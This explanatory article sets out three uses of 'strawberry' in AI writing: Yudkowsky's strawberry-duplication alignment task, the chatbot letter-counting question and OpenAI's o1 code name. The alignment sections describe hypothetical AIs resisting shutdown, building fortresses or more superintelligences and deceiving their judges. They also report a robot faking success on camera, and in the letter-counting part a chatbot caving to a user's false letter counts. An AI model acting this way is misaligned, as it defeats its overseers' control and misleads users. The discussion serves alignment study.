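# "Strawberry" in AI: the duplication task, the letter-counting question and OpenAI's code name

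## What "strawberry" means in writing about AI

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the word "strawberry" has three main meanings. It can stand for a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes on the dangers of AI. It can stand for a spelling question that chatbots used to get wrong. Or it can be the code name of a project at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Three invented sentences show the difference:

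- "Nobody knows how to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate and then stop."
- "The chatbot still finds only two r's in strawberry."
- "OpenAI hopes to ship Strawberry in the autumn."

### The three meanings

The sentence about the plate alludes to the duplication task, in which an AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, but not necessarily the molecules, and then do nothing else. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the task in February 2018 on the writer Sam Harris's podcast. MIRI's transcript is titled *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. In that version, the AI must make the strawberries without destroying the universe. The stricter requirement that it do nothing else appears in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Nobody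 has run the task on a machine, and it has no score.

The chatbot sentence alludes to the letter question, "How many r's are in strawberry?", which people put to a language model, the kind of program that runs inside a chatbot. The right answer is three, one in "straw" and two in "berry", and the usual wrong answer is two. The wording of this question also varies, but anyone can check the answer by eye and change the word. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) turned the question into a template, with blanks for the letter and the word, and put it to several models with 500 random words.

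It is unclear who first asked the letter question. *LLM The Genius Paradox* credits a 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) dates the first discussion to about two years before the paper was written, which would be around the start of 2024.

In the sentence about shipping, the word is a proper name. Project Strawberry was OpenAI's internal name for its work on models that reason at length before they answer. The public learned of it in July 2024 from Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, which also reported that the project had earlier been called Q* (said "Q star"). OpenAI released the result as o1 that September. The investment firm Sequoia Capital later interviewed three members of the o1 team, and the introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya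 & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* uses the phrase "o1 (aka Strawberry)". People used the code name for both the project and the resulting model.

| | Duplication task | Letter question | Project Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Thought experiment | Test question | Product code name |
| First user | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Unclear; *LLM The Genius Paradox* credits Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI staff |
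| When | By February 2018 | Around the start of 2024 | By May 2024 inside OpenAI; public in July 2024 |
| What it is about | Directing a very capable AI at one limited job | Counting the letters in a word | Training language models to reason before they answer |
| Words that usually stand near it | "on a plate", "identical", "cellular", "nothing else" | "r's", "how many", "count", "tokens" | "Q*", "o1", "OpenAI", "reasoning" |

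Readers sometimes confuse the duplication task with an older strawberry example of Yudkowsky's. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page from about 2016 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, describes an AI that has to make sure there is a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. The task involves no copying and no plate, and an ordinary strawberry from a supermarket would do. The difficulty is teaching the AI what a strawberry is. If the AI learns from a button that a human presses on seeing a strawberry, a convincing plastic one works just as well.

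### Terms

The duplication task comes from research on *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky gives the modest example of an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world. An AI that found the cure through lethal experiments on the public would be capable but not aligned.

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The term matters because an AI's goal can give it a reason to resist. An AI trying to cure Alzheimer's, for example, has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes, because it can't work on a cure while it is off.

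*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Generality comes in degrees. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could learn only the board game Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned Go and, in a separate run with the same design, chess. Yudkowsky called that a step towards generality, though well short of the human kind. The duplication task assumes a machine much nearer to AGI, because it would have to invent its own biotechnology.

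The letter-counting question is put to *language models*, which are programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. After "the cat sat on the", a language model rates "mat" as more likely than "democracy". ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

A language model receives text as *tokens* rather than letter by letter. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character, and each has a number. A typical model has 50,000 to 200,000 distinct tokens, according to Daniele Barolo's *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). "Cat" may be one token, but "strawberry" is often split into "st", "raw" and "berry". *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) connects this split with the miscounting.

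To understand Project Strawberry, the reader also needs the term *chain of thought*, which means the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Users could already get a model to do this by adding "think step by step" to a question, a trick that Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) traces to a paper from May 2022.

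In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries something and gets a score, called a reward, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. A chess program can learn this way from wins and losses alone, and a language model can learn from mathematics problems with known answers.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The relevant example here is o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that training taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes, and try another approach when the current one was not working. Such models soon became common. By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report was crediting "reasoning systems" in general with better results in mathematics, coding and science, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from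 the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

### Events from 2016 to 2026

- About 2016: Yudkowsky writes of an AI that must get a strawberry onto a pedestal.
- February 2018: Yudkowsky describes the duplication task on Harris's podcast.
- 2022: Soares calls the duplication task "the strawberry problem".
- 2023: Reuters reports on an OpenAI project named Q*.
- Around the start of 2024: People begin to discuss the letter question.
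- July 2024: Reuters reports that Q* has become Strawberry.
- August 2024: Screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's go round social media, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posts a photograph of strawberries.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases an early version of o1, called o1-preview.
- October 2024: *LLM The Genius Paradox* extends the letter question to hundreds of other words.
- December 2024: *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes the letter question as a "now-classic" way to trick a model.
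- January 2025: *State Stream Transformer (SST)* uses the name "Strawberry Problem" for the letter question.
- May 2025: Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, put the same name in a title.
- 28 July 2025: OpenAI stops offering o1-preview to software developers, by the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models on the way out.
- January 2026: *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that leading models now answer the letter question correctly when asked directly, but still slip on variants.
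- 23 October 2026: OpenAI's scheduled shutdown date for o1 arrives.

By November 2026, o1 was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown. Although the product is gone, writers still use its code name, mostly when writing about 2024.

### "The strawberry problem" and other ambiguous phrases

"The strawberry problem" is the phrase most likely to mislead, because writers use it for two different things. Soares used it in 2022 for the duplication task, which he described as something Yudkowsky had long been pointing to. Cosma and colleagues, in a November 2025 conference paper, use it for the letter-counting question, as does *State Stream Transformer (SST)*. Someone who searches for the phrase will find both uses, often in sources that don't mention the other.

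In anything written before 2024, "the strawberry problem" almost certainly means the duplication task, since the letter question was not yet in circulation. In later texts, the reader has to rely on context. For example, "We are no closer to solving the strawberry problem" is about controlling very capable machines if it appears in an essay about AGI, but about counting letters if it appears in a paper on how language models handle spelling.

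When the context doesn't make the meaning clear, it helps to ask what would count as success. If success is the answer "three", the sentence is about the letter-counting question. If success is a machine putting two matching strawberries on a plate and then doing nothing else to the world, the sentence is about the duplication task. If Strawberry is something OpenAI trained, demonstrated or released, rather than a puzzle to solve, the sentence is about the OpenAI project.

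The verbs also help show which strawberry a writer means. "Count", "spell" and "tokenize" usually go with the letter question, and "copy", "place" and "duplicate" with Yudkowsky's duplication task. If a chatbot is named nearby, as in "Gemini fails the strawberry problem", the writer nearly always means the letter question, since the duplication task isn't used to test chatbots.

Capitalization doesn't reliably identify the code name. The code name has a capital and no article, as in "Strawberry was slow", but the letter-counting question is also capitalized when "Strawberry Problem" is used as a title.

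"Strawberry alignment" and "strawberry-grade alignment" are less ambiguous because they refer only to Yudkowsky's example. They mean the ability to get an AGI to carry out one limited task, as difficult as the one in his example, safely and reliably. Writers who use these phrases usually contrast this ability with a much more ambitious aim, an AI that works out what humanity as a whole would want and acts on it.

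Some passages use two of the meanings together, so each mention has to be read separately. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, posted on the linguistics blog Language Log on 28 August 2024, collected examples of chatbots insisting on two r's, then asked what OpenAI's "Strawberry Project" was and whether it would add the ability to count. The first "strawberry" is the word itself, and the second is the name of software that was then unreleased. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* puts the two meanings closer together, noting in a passage on the letter question that o1-preview, "intentionally code-named 'Strawberry'", gets the answer right. Here the name refers to the project. "Intentionally" adds a claim about why OpenAI picked the name, which a reader can reject and still identify the project correctly.

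## Yudkowsky's task: two identical strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky was using strawberries to explain alignment more than a year before he described the duplication task on Harris's podcast. His Arbital page about the strawberry on a pedestal, which he last edited in September 2016, explains step by step how an AI could learn the wrong idea of what a strawberry is.

### The strawberry on the pedestal

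Two people train the AI. User1 puts objects in front of its webcam, some of them strawberries. User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press labels the scene as a positive example, and the AI has to work out what the positive examples have in common.

A button press is the last step in a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The trainers have the fruit in mind, which is near the start of the chain, but the labels come from the button press at the end.

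In an invented example, the training covers 1,000 scenes. In two of them a plastic strawberry fools User2, and in another she slips on a banana peel (Yudkowsky's own example) and accidentally presses the button, labeling a scarf as a strawberry. An AI that has learned the concept "strawberry" predicts 997 of the labels. An AI that has learned "whatever User2 takes for a strawberry" also gets the plastic ones right, and predicts 999. Only "whatever pushes the button" predicts all 1,000, because it covers the slip. A concept from late in the chain covers everything that leads to a press, including whether the object is a strawberry, while an earlier concept misses accidents that happen after it. The wrong concept therefore fits the labels better as the AI learns more about people and buttons.

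The AI then acts on what it has learned. It might make a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or build a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Letting the AI check its understanding by experiment makes things worse, because each trick gets the button pressed and so returns a yes.

A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a small real-world case that the commenter had heard about from the AI researcher Chelsea Finn. Researchers had trained a robot to put a block into a slot and to recognize success through its cameras. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. As the commenter remembered it, the researchers solved the problem by giving the robot data on the positions of its joints. That works as long as the robot can't find a way to make the joint data misleading too.

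The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this kind of problem more important than the duplication task. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes to define a strawberry as the usual common cause of observations that go together, such as red colour, a green stem, seeds and flavour. A plan would pass only if it produced those observations in the usual way, so a fake would fail even if no human could spot it. ARC wants the check to work even if the AI must fight a military campaign to get the last surviving strawberry to the plate. Parts of the proposal are still a sketch, and ARC isn't sure that they will work.

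### The duplication task, clause by clause

The task came up in 2018 after Harris asked about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Yudkowsky thought that people who look for a clever English sentence to govern an AI misjudge where the difficulty lies. In the transcript that MIRI published, he said that getting the two strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe is "already 90% of the work, if not 99%". He didn't think the work was impossible, and said that a textbook from sixty years in the future might make it look fairly simple. He feared that a safe AI would take two years longer to build than a careless one.

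In 2022, Soares read the task as a test of capability, direction and corrigibility. *Low impact agency* (2023) breaks it down in nearly the same way, and says that an AI that passed the test would be powerful, steerable and safe.

The copying is the part that demands capability, because nobody knows how to build a strawberry that matches another cell for cell. Yudkowsky wanted a task beyond present technology but clearly possible under the laws of physics. When he restated it on the Bankless podcast in 2023, he said the copy should look the same as the original under an ordinary optical microscope, but perhaps not under a scanning electron microscope.

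Direction means that people asked for strawberries and got strawberries. Soares separates how to aim an AGI at all from where to aim it, and thinks the "how" is harder. Both he and Yudkowsky argue from evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, but humans want many other things and invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers bit by bit to improve its score. Yudkowsky thinks this could also produce a mind that scores well in training but wants something else.

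The clause about doing nothing else is where the AI can succeed with the strawberries and still ruin everything. Yudkowsky lists some of the ways:

- The AI builds more superintelligences to help with the work.
- It stops people from switching it off.
- It builds giant fortresses around the strawberries, to bring the probability that they are on the plate as close to 1 as it can.

The fortresses show the problem best. The strawberries may already be on the plate by then, but an AI maximizing its certainty of success can always raise it further, for example from 99.99% to 99.999%. In all of these cases, the AI takes the task too far without having misunderstood the request or turned against people.

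Telling the AI to keep its effects small doesn't obviously solve this. In Arbital's example, an AI that has to paint cars pink, and also tries as hard as it can to minimize its impact, might freeze everything within reach or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint. The designers want an AI that paints the car, sees that the job has gone well enough, and stops. An abort button has to switch off the AI and also stop any nanomachines it has already released.

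Yudkowsky chose strawberries because nothing of moral importance depends on them. He told Harris that the task doesn't sound like a trolley problem or a deep question about human flourishing. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* also sets philosophical doubts aside, because people know well enough what they mean by a strawberry as long as nobody is trying to trick them. If an AI wrecked the world to make two identical strawberries, that would clearly be a failure of engineering, whereas if it did so to cure a disease, people could argue about whether it had weighed lives correctly.

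### Diamonds and strawberry fields

Writers on alignment also discuss a diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The duplication task is harder in one respect, because the AI has to stop. It would fail completely if it filled a galaxy with strawberries, whereas a diamond maximizer that filled a galaxy with diamond would be doing what its makers asked. Some readers think the duplication task is the easier of the two because it is bounded in space and time, and people can put the raw materials next to the machine. A diamond maximizer would have to break down every kind of material, defeat anyone who defended their territory, and perhaps deal with physics that nobody yet understands, such as the inside of black holes.

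Elon Musk has a different strawberry example, in which an AI that picks strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them and may end up destroying civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. The columnist Matt Levine recounts it in a passage that the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes. It is a version of the better-known story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Musk's AI has an open-ended goal, but Yudkowsky thinks that asking for a fixed number would not solve the problem, because an AI that had to produce exactly two strawberries would also destroy the world by default.

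### The argument and its critics

Yudkowsky gave Harris a conclusion and only part of an argument. With the help of Soares's essay, the whole might go like this:

1. An AI that can copy a strawberry cell by cell can invent powerful technology, so it could do enormous harm.
2. Whatever its goal, such an AI has reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and guard its results, so its makers have to build the restraint in.
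3. Current training methods can't reliably give such an AI the goal that its makers intended.
4. Teaching it morality as well would add comparatively little to the difficulty.

If all this is right, the strawberry task contains most of the alignment problem. Critics have disputed every step of the argument, mostly in online discussions of Yudkowsky's and Soares's writing.

#### Would copying a strawberry take a powerful AI?

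One critic thinks patient laboratory work might be enough. Researchers could start from genetically identical strawberry ovules, strip the genome down to the minimum, grow the fruit in the dark at a constant temperature, and control growth from outside until two fruits came out the same. The critic guesses this would take a thousand people a hundred years. Another reader replied that tiny differences would compound as the fruit grew, so the process would need constant measurement and correction. The critic agreed and expected the first plan to fail in other ways too. But the critic thought the work would mean solving a very large number of small problems and would not need a great insight.

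A quicker version of the objection uses narrow AI programs, each handling one component: designing proteins, scanning the original strawberry, working out its structure from the scan, or printing the copy. None of them would need to plan more than a month ahead. Soares has described similar plans as attempts to bypass the central problem, and he doesn't expect them to work.

The hundred-year project is a fair objection to the task's wording, which sets no deadline, but adding one would fix that. The narrow programs are a stronger objection. If they worked, people could make the two strawberries without aligning a general AI, and the task would be a poor test of whether anyone can align one.

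#### What counts as "nothing else"?

The clause is impossible to satisfy literally, because the AI must get its atoms from somewhere, use electricity and give off heat. A defender of the task replied that Yudkowsky means the AI shouldn't steer or directly change the large-scale state of the world. Under this reading, people could fill a room with supplies, or a football stadium if necessary, and the AI could do whatever it needed to inside.

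Walls don't settle the matter, however. Another participant pointed out that an AI that cared only about a cube of space one metre across might release as much waste heat into its surroundings as a nuclear bomb. *Low impact agency* is sympathetic to the approach but admits that low impact is hard to define formally. A warm room is clearly acceptable and a fortress clearly isn't, but the cases in between are uncertain, and drawing that line for a machine is a large part of the task.

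The critic who complained about the boundary suggested a different test, in which a simple robot walks into a stranger's home and makes coffee. It would be easy to check whether the robot had affected anything outside the house. The defender thought this test was much too easy, since a person could steer the robot by remote control.

#### Would a good AI pass?

A commenter under Soares's essay argued that even an aligned AI would fail the task. About 1.8 people die every second, and an AI that cared about them wouldn't make two strawberries and then do nothing, especially if other people were close to building a dangerous AI. The task might then be harder than achieving the alignment that humanity needs.

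This is a good objection to treating the task as a test of benevolence, but Soares doesn't treat it as one. He thinks the first AGIs will arrive under great time pressure, and that people should give them simple, limited jobs that end the immediate danger and leave the larger questions about the future for later. For such a job, he wants an AI that stands idle when its operators want it to.

#### Are such narrow goals natural?

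The same commenter doubted that anyone could train a mind to want a single strawberry, and argued that nobody could raise a child whose only real value was strawberry duplication. The commenter also argued that if training produced habits of thought that led an AI to make one strawberry, those habits would probably lead it to make another, and to protect itself so that it could. The commenter thought it would be far easier to build an AI that wanted lots of dogs to exist, because people do grow up to care about dogs.

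Another critic argued that training data contains countless examples of people following instructions, doing science and avoiding damage, but none of anyone duplicating a strawberry. It would therefore make sense to train an AI on those broad aims and then tell it to duplicate the strawberry. The AI would then have many values besides strawberry duplication.

Soares accepts that some goals are easier to give an AI than others. He worries about what happens when its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, an event he calls the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company, OpenMind, whose systems let certain characters remove them from games and don't strip-mine in Minecraft, so it concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI masters new fields. Accurate thinking works there as well as it did before, but the trained restraint fails because it conflicts with whatever the AI is now trying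 to achieve.

The main precedent for this is human evolution, which is a single case, and critics reject the comparison. They argue that evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, while gradient descent acts directly on an AI's values. The two sides agree more than they seem to about whether the AI would stop. The commenter expects a strawberry-making AI to keep making strawberries and to protect itself, which is much of what Yudkowsky fears. They disagree about whether anyone needs to build an AI with so narrow a goal.

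#### Might human values be easier?

Another objection is that it might be easier to get an AI to learn what people want than to get it to put a strawberry on a plate safely. What a given agent wants might have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas "without undesirable side effects" depends on a great many human opinions about what is undesirable.

Yudkowsky answered that this would be true if humans had a utility function (a consistent numerical ranking of every outcome) and we knew what it was. In practice, he argued, the AI would have to learn from human judgements about safe situations and apply them to dangerous ones, where it might be able to deceive the judges or take them apart. He considers this much harder than training an AI to be corrigible. A participant who largely shared his view conceded that the limited task might not be strictly easier, but thought it was the better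 bet when time is short, because an AI with slightly wrong human values could cause far more suffering than a slightly flawed AI built to make strawberries.

Some formal work supports Yudkowsky's ordering. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarizes two papers for the January 2026 AAAI conference. They prove that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable even in best-case scenarios, and that corrigibility belongs to a narrow set of objectives that avoid the main limit. A reader of the summary pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of training text hold about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others. If ordinary text contains most of what an AI needs to know about human values, the limit may matter less in practice than in theory.

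Experience with language models is some evidence against the view that getting an AI to do what its makers intend is nearly the whole problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, judges most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned". It even describes the choice between trusting the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human as a close call. But Soares had written in 2022 that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expects models to look better and better on such measures until the sharp left turn.

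To some critics, that sounds like a theory no evidence could disprove. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and analogies in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the dispute, since their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. But their complaint also fits the strawberry task, which nobody has run. Soares admits that people who doubt his view are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which levels.

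## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, many people asked chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry". ChatGPT usually answered two. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini often did the same, and the chatbots didn't always correct themselves when users pointed out the third r.

The earliest clearly dated example seems to be a blog post of 10 August 2024, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*. Its author had seen a Mastodon post in which ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still gave the total for "strawberry" as two. The author then got the answer "two" from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The Mastodon post was already going viral, so the question must be older than the blog post.

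Nobody has established where the question began. In a Straight Dope message board thread, *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, one poster said it was a common trick question for humans long before ChatGPT existed. The person who started the thread had found it on TikTok, and another poster remembered seeing it long before. In a satire by Alberto Romero, which the linguistics blog quoted in *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, users discover the mistake soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but the date is part of the satire.

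By late August the question was everywhere. The examples that Language Log collected include a complaint from the author John Scalzi, who had brought a chatbot round to three, asked again in the same conversation, and got the wrong number back. TechCrunch and Inc. both ran articles that week. On TikTok, a software engineer who posts as Alberta Tech explained that the model "never gets to actually see the word strawberry", as the Inquirer reported in *Why can’t AI models answer the question, ‘how many Rs are there in the word strawberry?’*

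### Tokens and letters

Her explanation is the usual one. GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The model can't tell from the number 15717 that "berry" contains two r's. It has to learn that during training, for example from text in which somebody spells the word out.

Sources disagree about how GPT-4o splits the word into tokens. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives them as "str", "raw" and "berry", but this must be an error, because those tokens spell "strrawberry", which has four r's. GPT-4's split doesn't settle the question, because GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, according to *OpenAI 言語モデルごとのエンコーディング一覧*, a Japanese list of OpenAI's encodings. The tokens are almost certainly "st", "raw" and "berry", which spell the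 word correctly and differ from the published version by one letter.

The split also depends on what surrounds the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists versions of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and finds that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. The website Clawdemy shows the whole word as a single token, number 73700, possibly because of a space in front of it. A model has to learn the spelling of each of these tokens separately.

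This makes the question harder, but it doesn't make it impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves a simple proposition: if a text consists of tokens joined end to end, the number of times a letter occurs in the text is the sum of the numbers for each token. For GPT-4's split, the sum is:

r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

The tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, which also add up to 3. A model could therefore answer correctly without receiving individual letters if it had learned how many r's each token contains. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, so a table covering all 26 letters would need about 5.2 million small numbers, which isn't much for a network with billions of parameters. Boman's proof is about what a model could do and includes no experiments on what models actually do.

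Tokens also don't explain why the wrong answer is so often "two". One Straight Dope poster grew up understanding "How many r's in strawberry?" as a question about whether to write "-bery" or "-berry", and said their mother would also have answered "two". If the training text contains exchanges like that, a model could reasonably have learned to answer "two". Another poster got "two" when they asked how many r's there were, but "three" when they asked how many times the letter appeared. That fits the theory, but a third poster used nearly the same wording as the second question with an older ChatGPT and still got "two".

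### GPT-4o on 7,790 words

Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, with short and long words equally represented. It got 1,188 wrong, or about 15%, which is a poor result for such a simple task. Many English words have no r or only one, and "strawberry" is harder than most because the letter repeats. In a study by Fu and colleagues that Boman summarizes, models made more mistakes when a word was long, had many tokens or repeated a letter. How common the word was made little difference.

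The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were words with their correct r counts, and none of them appeared in the test. Mistakes on the test words fell from 1,188 to 57. The team also trained separate versions on a's and on m's, and tested each version on all three letters:

| Percentage of words wrong | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
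|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Trained to count r | 0.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Trained to count a | 8.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Trained to count m | 5.3 | 13.0 | 0.6 |

Training on r's cut the mistakes on m's from 11.8% to 1.6%, although the examples contained no m counts. GPT-4o must already have contained a good deal of information about which tokens contain an m, and the training seems to have made it use that information. The training didn't have the same effect on a's, and Conde and colleagues don't explain why.

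*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes the opposite approach, giving the model the letters from the start. The researchers trained two language models with about 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on the same data. One received ordinary tokens, and the other received tokens with their spelling mixed in. On 2,450 counting questions, the first model got 12.6% right and the second got 27.4%. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the first answered two and the second answered three. Neither model could spell any word backwards.

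### Looking for the count inside the model

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as how many r's a word has. If the probe works on words it wasn't trained on, the numbers probably contain that information.

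Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tried this on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They first gave the models 10,000 unfinished sentences, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the next number as the answer. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most of the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered one regardless of the word, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

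The probes did much better, finding the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers also tracked how likely each answer was at successive layers. In the last few layers, the right answer became less likely relative to the model's stock answer. In one Qwen model, the final layer alone made "one" about 30% more likely. Larger models had the same problem, and models trained to follow instructions reached only about 40% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models work out the count and then suppress it.

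*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 24 November 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion. The researchers probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found a flaw in their own counting test. They had included similar numbers of words for each answer, but a word must be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. A predictor that used only word length was therefore right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The probes beat the best predictor of this kind in only 2 of the 16 models.

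Matching the words for length didn't solve the problem. About half of the questions whose answer was three asked about the letter e, so the answer could be guessed from the letter, and the answer for words with no repeated letters was always one. The team rebuilt the test using words with exactly two repeated letters and spread the questions more evenly across letters. The best shortcut then scored 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models with three worked examples in the prompt and in all 16 with none.

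So the models hold some information about the count, but less than the first test seemed to show. Datta and colleagues chose their words in a similar way, with 1,000 for each count, so some of their 80% may reflect word length. In the rebuilt test, the models' own answers were still 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the probes, and larger models didn't close the gap. Acharya and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a probe learns from hundreds of examples and the model is given only three.

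Models can also miscount when the task doesn't require spelling. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times, with each "apple" exactly one token. Two models answered 8 and one answered 14, although probes could read the correct count from their internal representations almost perfectly. Venkatesh traced the mistake to particular components late in the network, and switching them off changed the wrong answer. Putting commas between the words fixed the count in two of these three models. The other two models, both from the Qwen family, counted correctly with or without commas.

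These are all small models that had to answer immediately. Nobody outside the companies can run the same probes on the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Spelling it out and running code

Typing "s t r a w b e r r y" usually gives each letter its own token, so the model can count the r tokens instead of recalling how multi-letter tokens are spelled. The August 2024 blog post reports a correct answer with this method, but also that the method had been unreliable before.

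A chain of thought can do the same job without the user's help. When a model writes out the letters one by one, they become part of the text it uses to produce the next word. It can then keep a running count instead of producing the total in a single step.

Having the letters in view doesn't guarantee the right answer, because a model's earlier mistakes and the user's claims can also influence it. In the Straight Dope thread, Copilot listed all ten letters and agreed that the third, eighth and ninth were r's, but still answered two, explaining that the third letter was the same as the other two. ChatGPT correctly found three r's in "yrrebwarts" on a second attempt, then agreed with a user who claimed to see four, and agreed again when the user suggested a fifth.

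Code is more reliable. The blog author asked ChatGPT to write and run a Python program, which counted the r's with `word.lower().count('r')`. Python stores the word as individual characters, so it can count them exactly. The model only has to write the word and the right instruction, which it can do without knowing how many r's there are. In 2024, though, a user had to know that the question was hard for ChatGPT and ask for a program.

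### Cranberry and seventeen

By November 2025 the leading models could answer the original question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that variants tried on 16 November soon produced mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question had an extra r in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis. The paper includes only a selection from a few attempts, so its examples don't show how often the models failed.

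On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could count the r's in "strawberry" "at long last". Users then asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and ChatGPT answered that it had one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave the answer as two. Both that article and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* raise the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry".

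Other evidence suggests that models have learned the answer to this particular question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from 7 January 2026 as signs that developers trained recent models on the question. In May a blogger asked ChatGPT how many e's "strawberry" has, and it answered three, according to *how many e are in strawberry* (2026). The word has one e, so ChatGPT seems to have given the answer to the better-known question about r's.

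None of this proves that OpenAI did it on purpose. Since 2024, many web pages have said that "strawberry" has three r's, and a model trained on them could learn the answer without anyone intending it. The person who started the Straight Dope thread expected something like this.

In September 2026 a video went viral in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. It spelled the word correctly several times but refused to change its answer. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so. The video therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6 counts letters. There seems to be no published letter-counting test of the strongest models of late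 2026.

### What a right or wrong answer shows

Some people take the mistake as proof that language models don't understand anything. David Cameron Staples, commenting on Language Log, argued that a model's output resembles an answer the way a papier-mâché car resembles a car, and that the model has no way of knowing whether it is true. Others think the question only exposes an oddity in how models receive text. The August 2024 blog post's author found the viral examples annoying for this reason. Conde and colleagues see no practical interest in the task itself, since an ordinary program can count letters far more efficiently.

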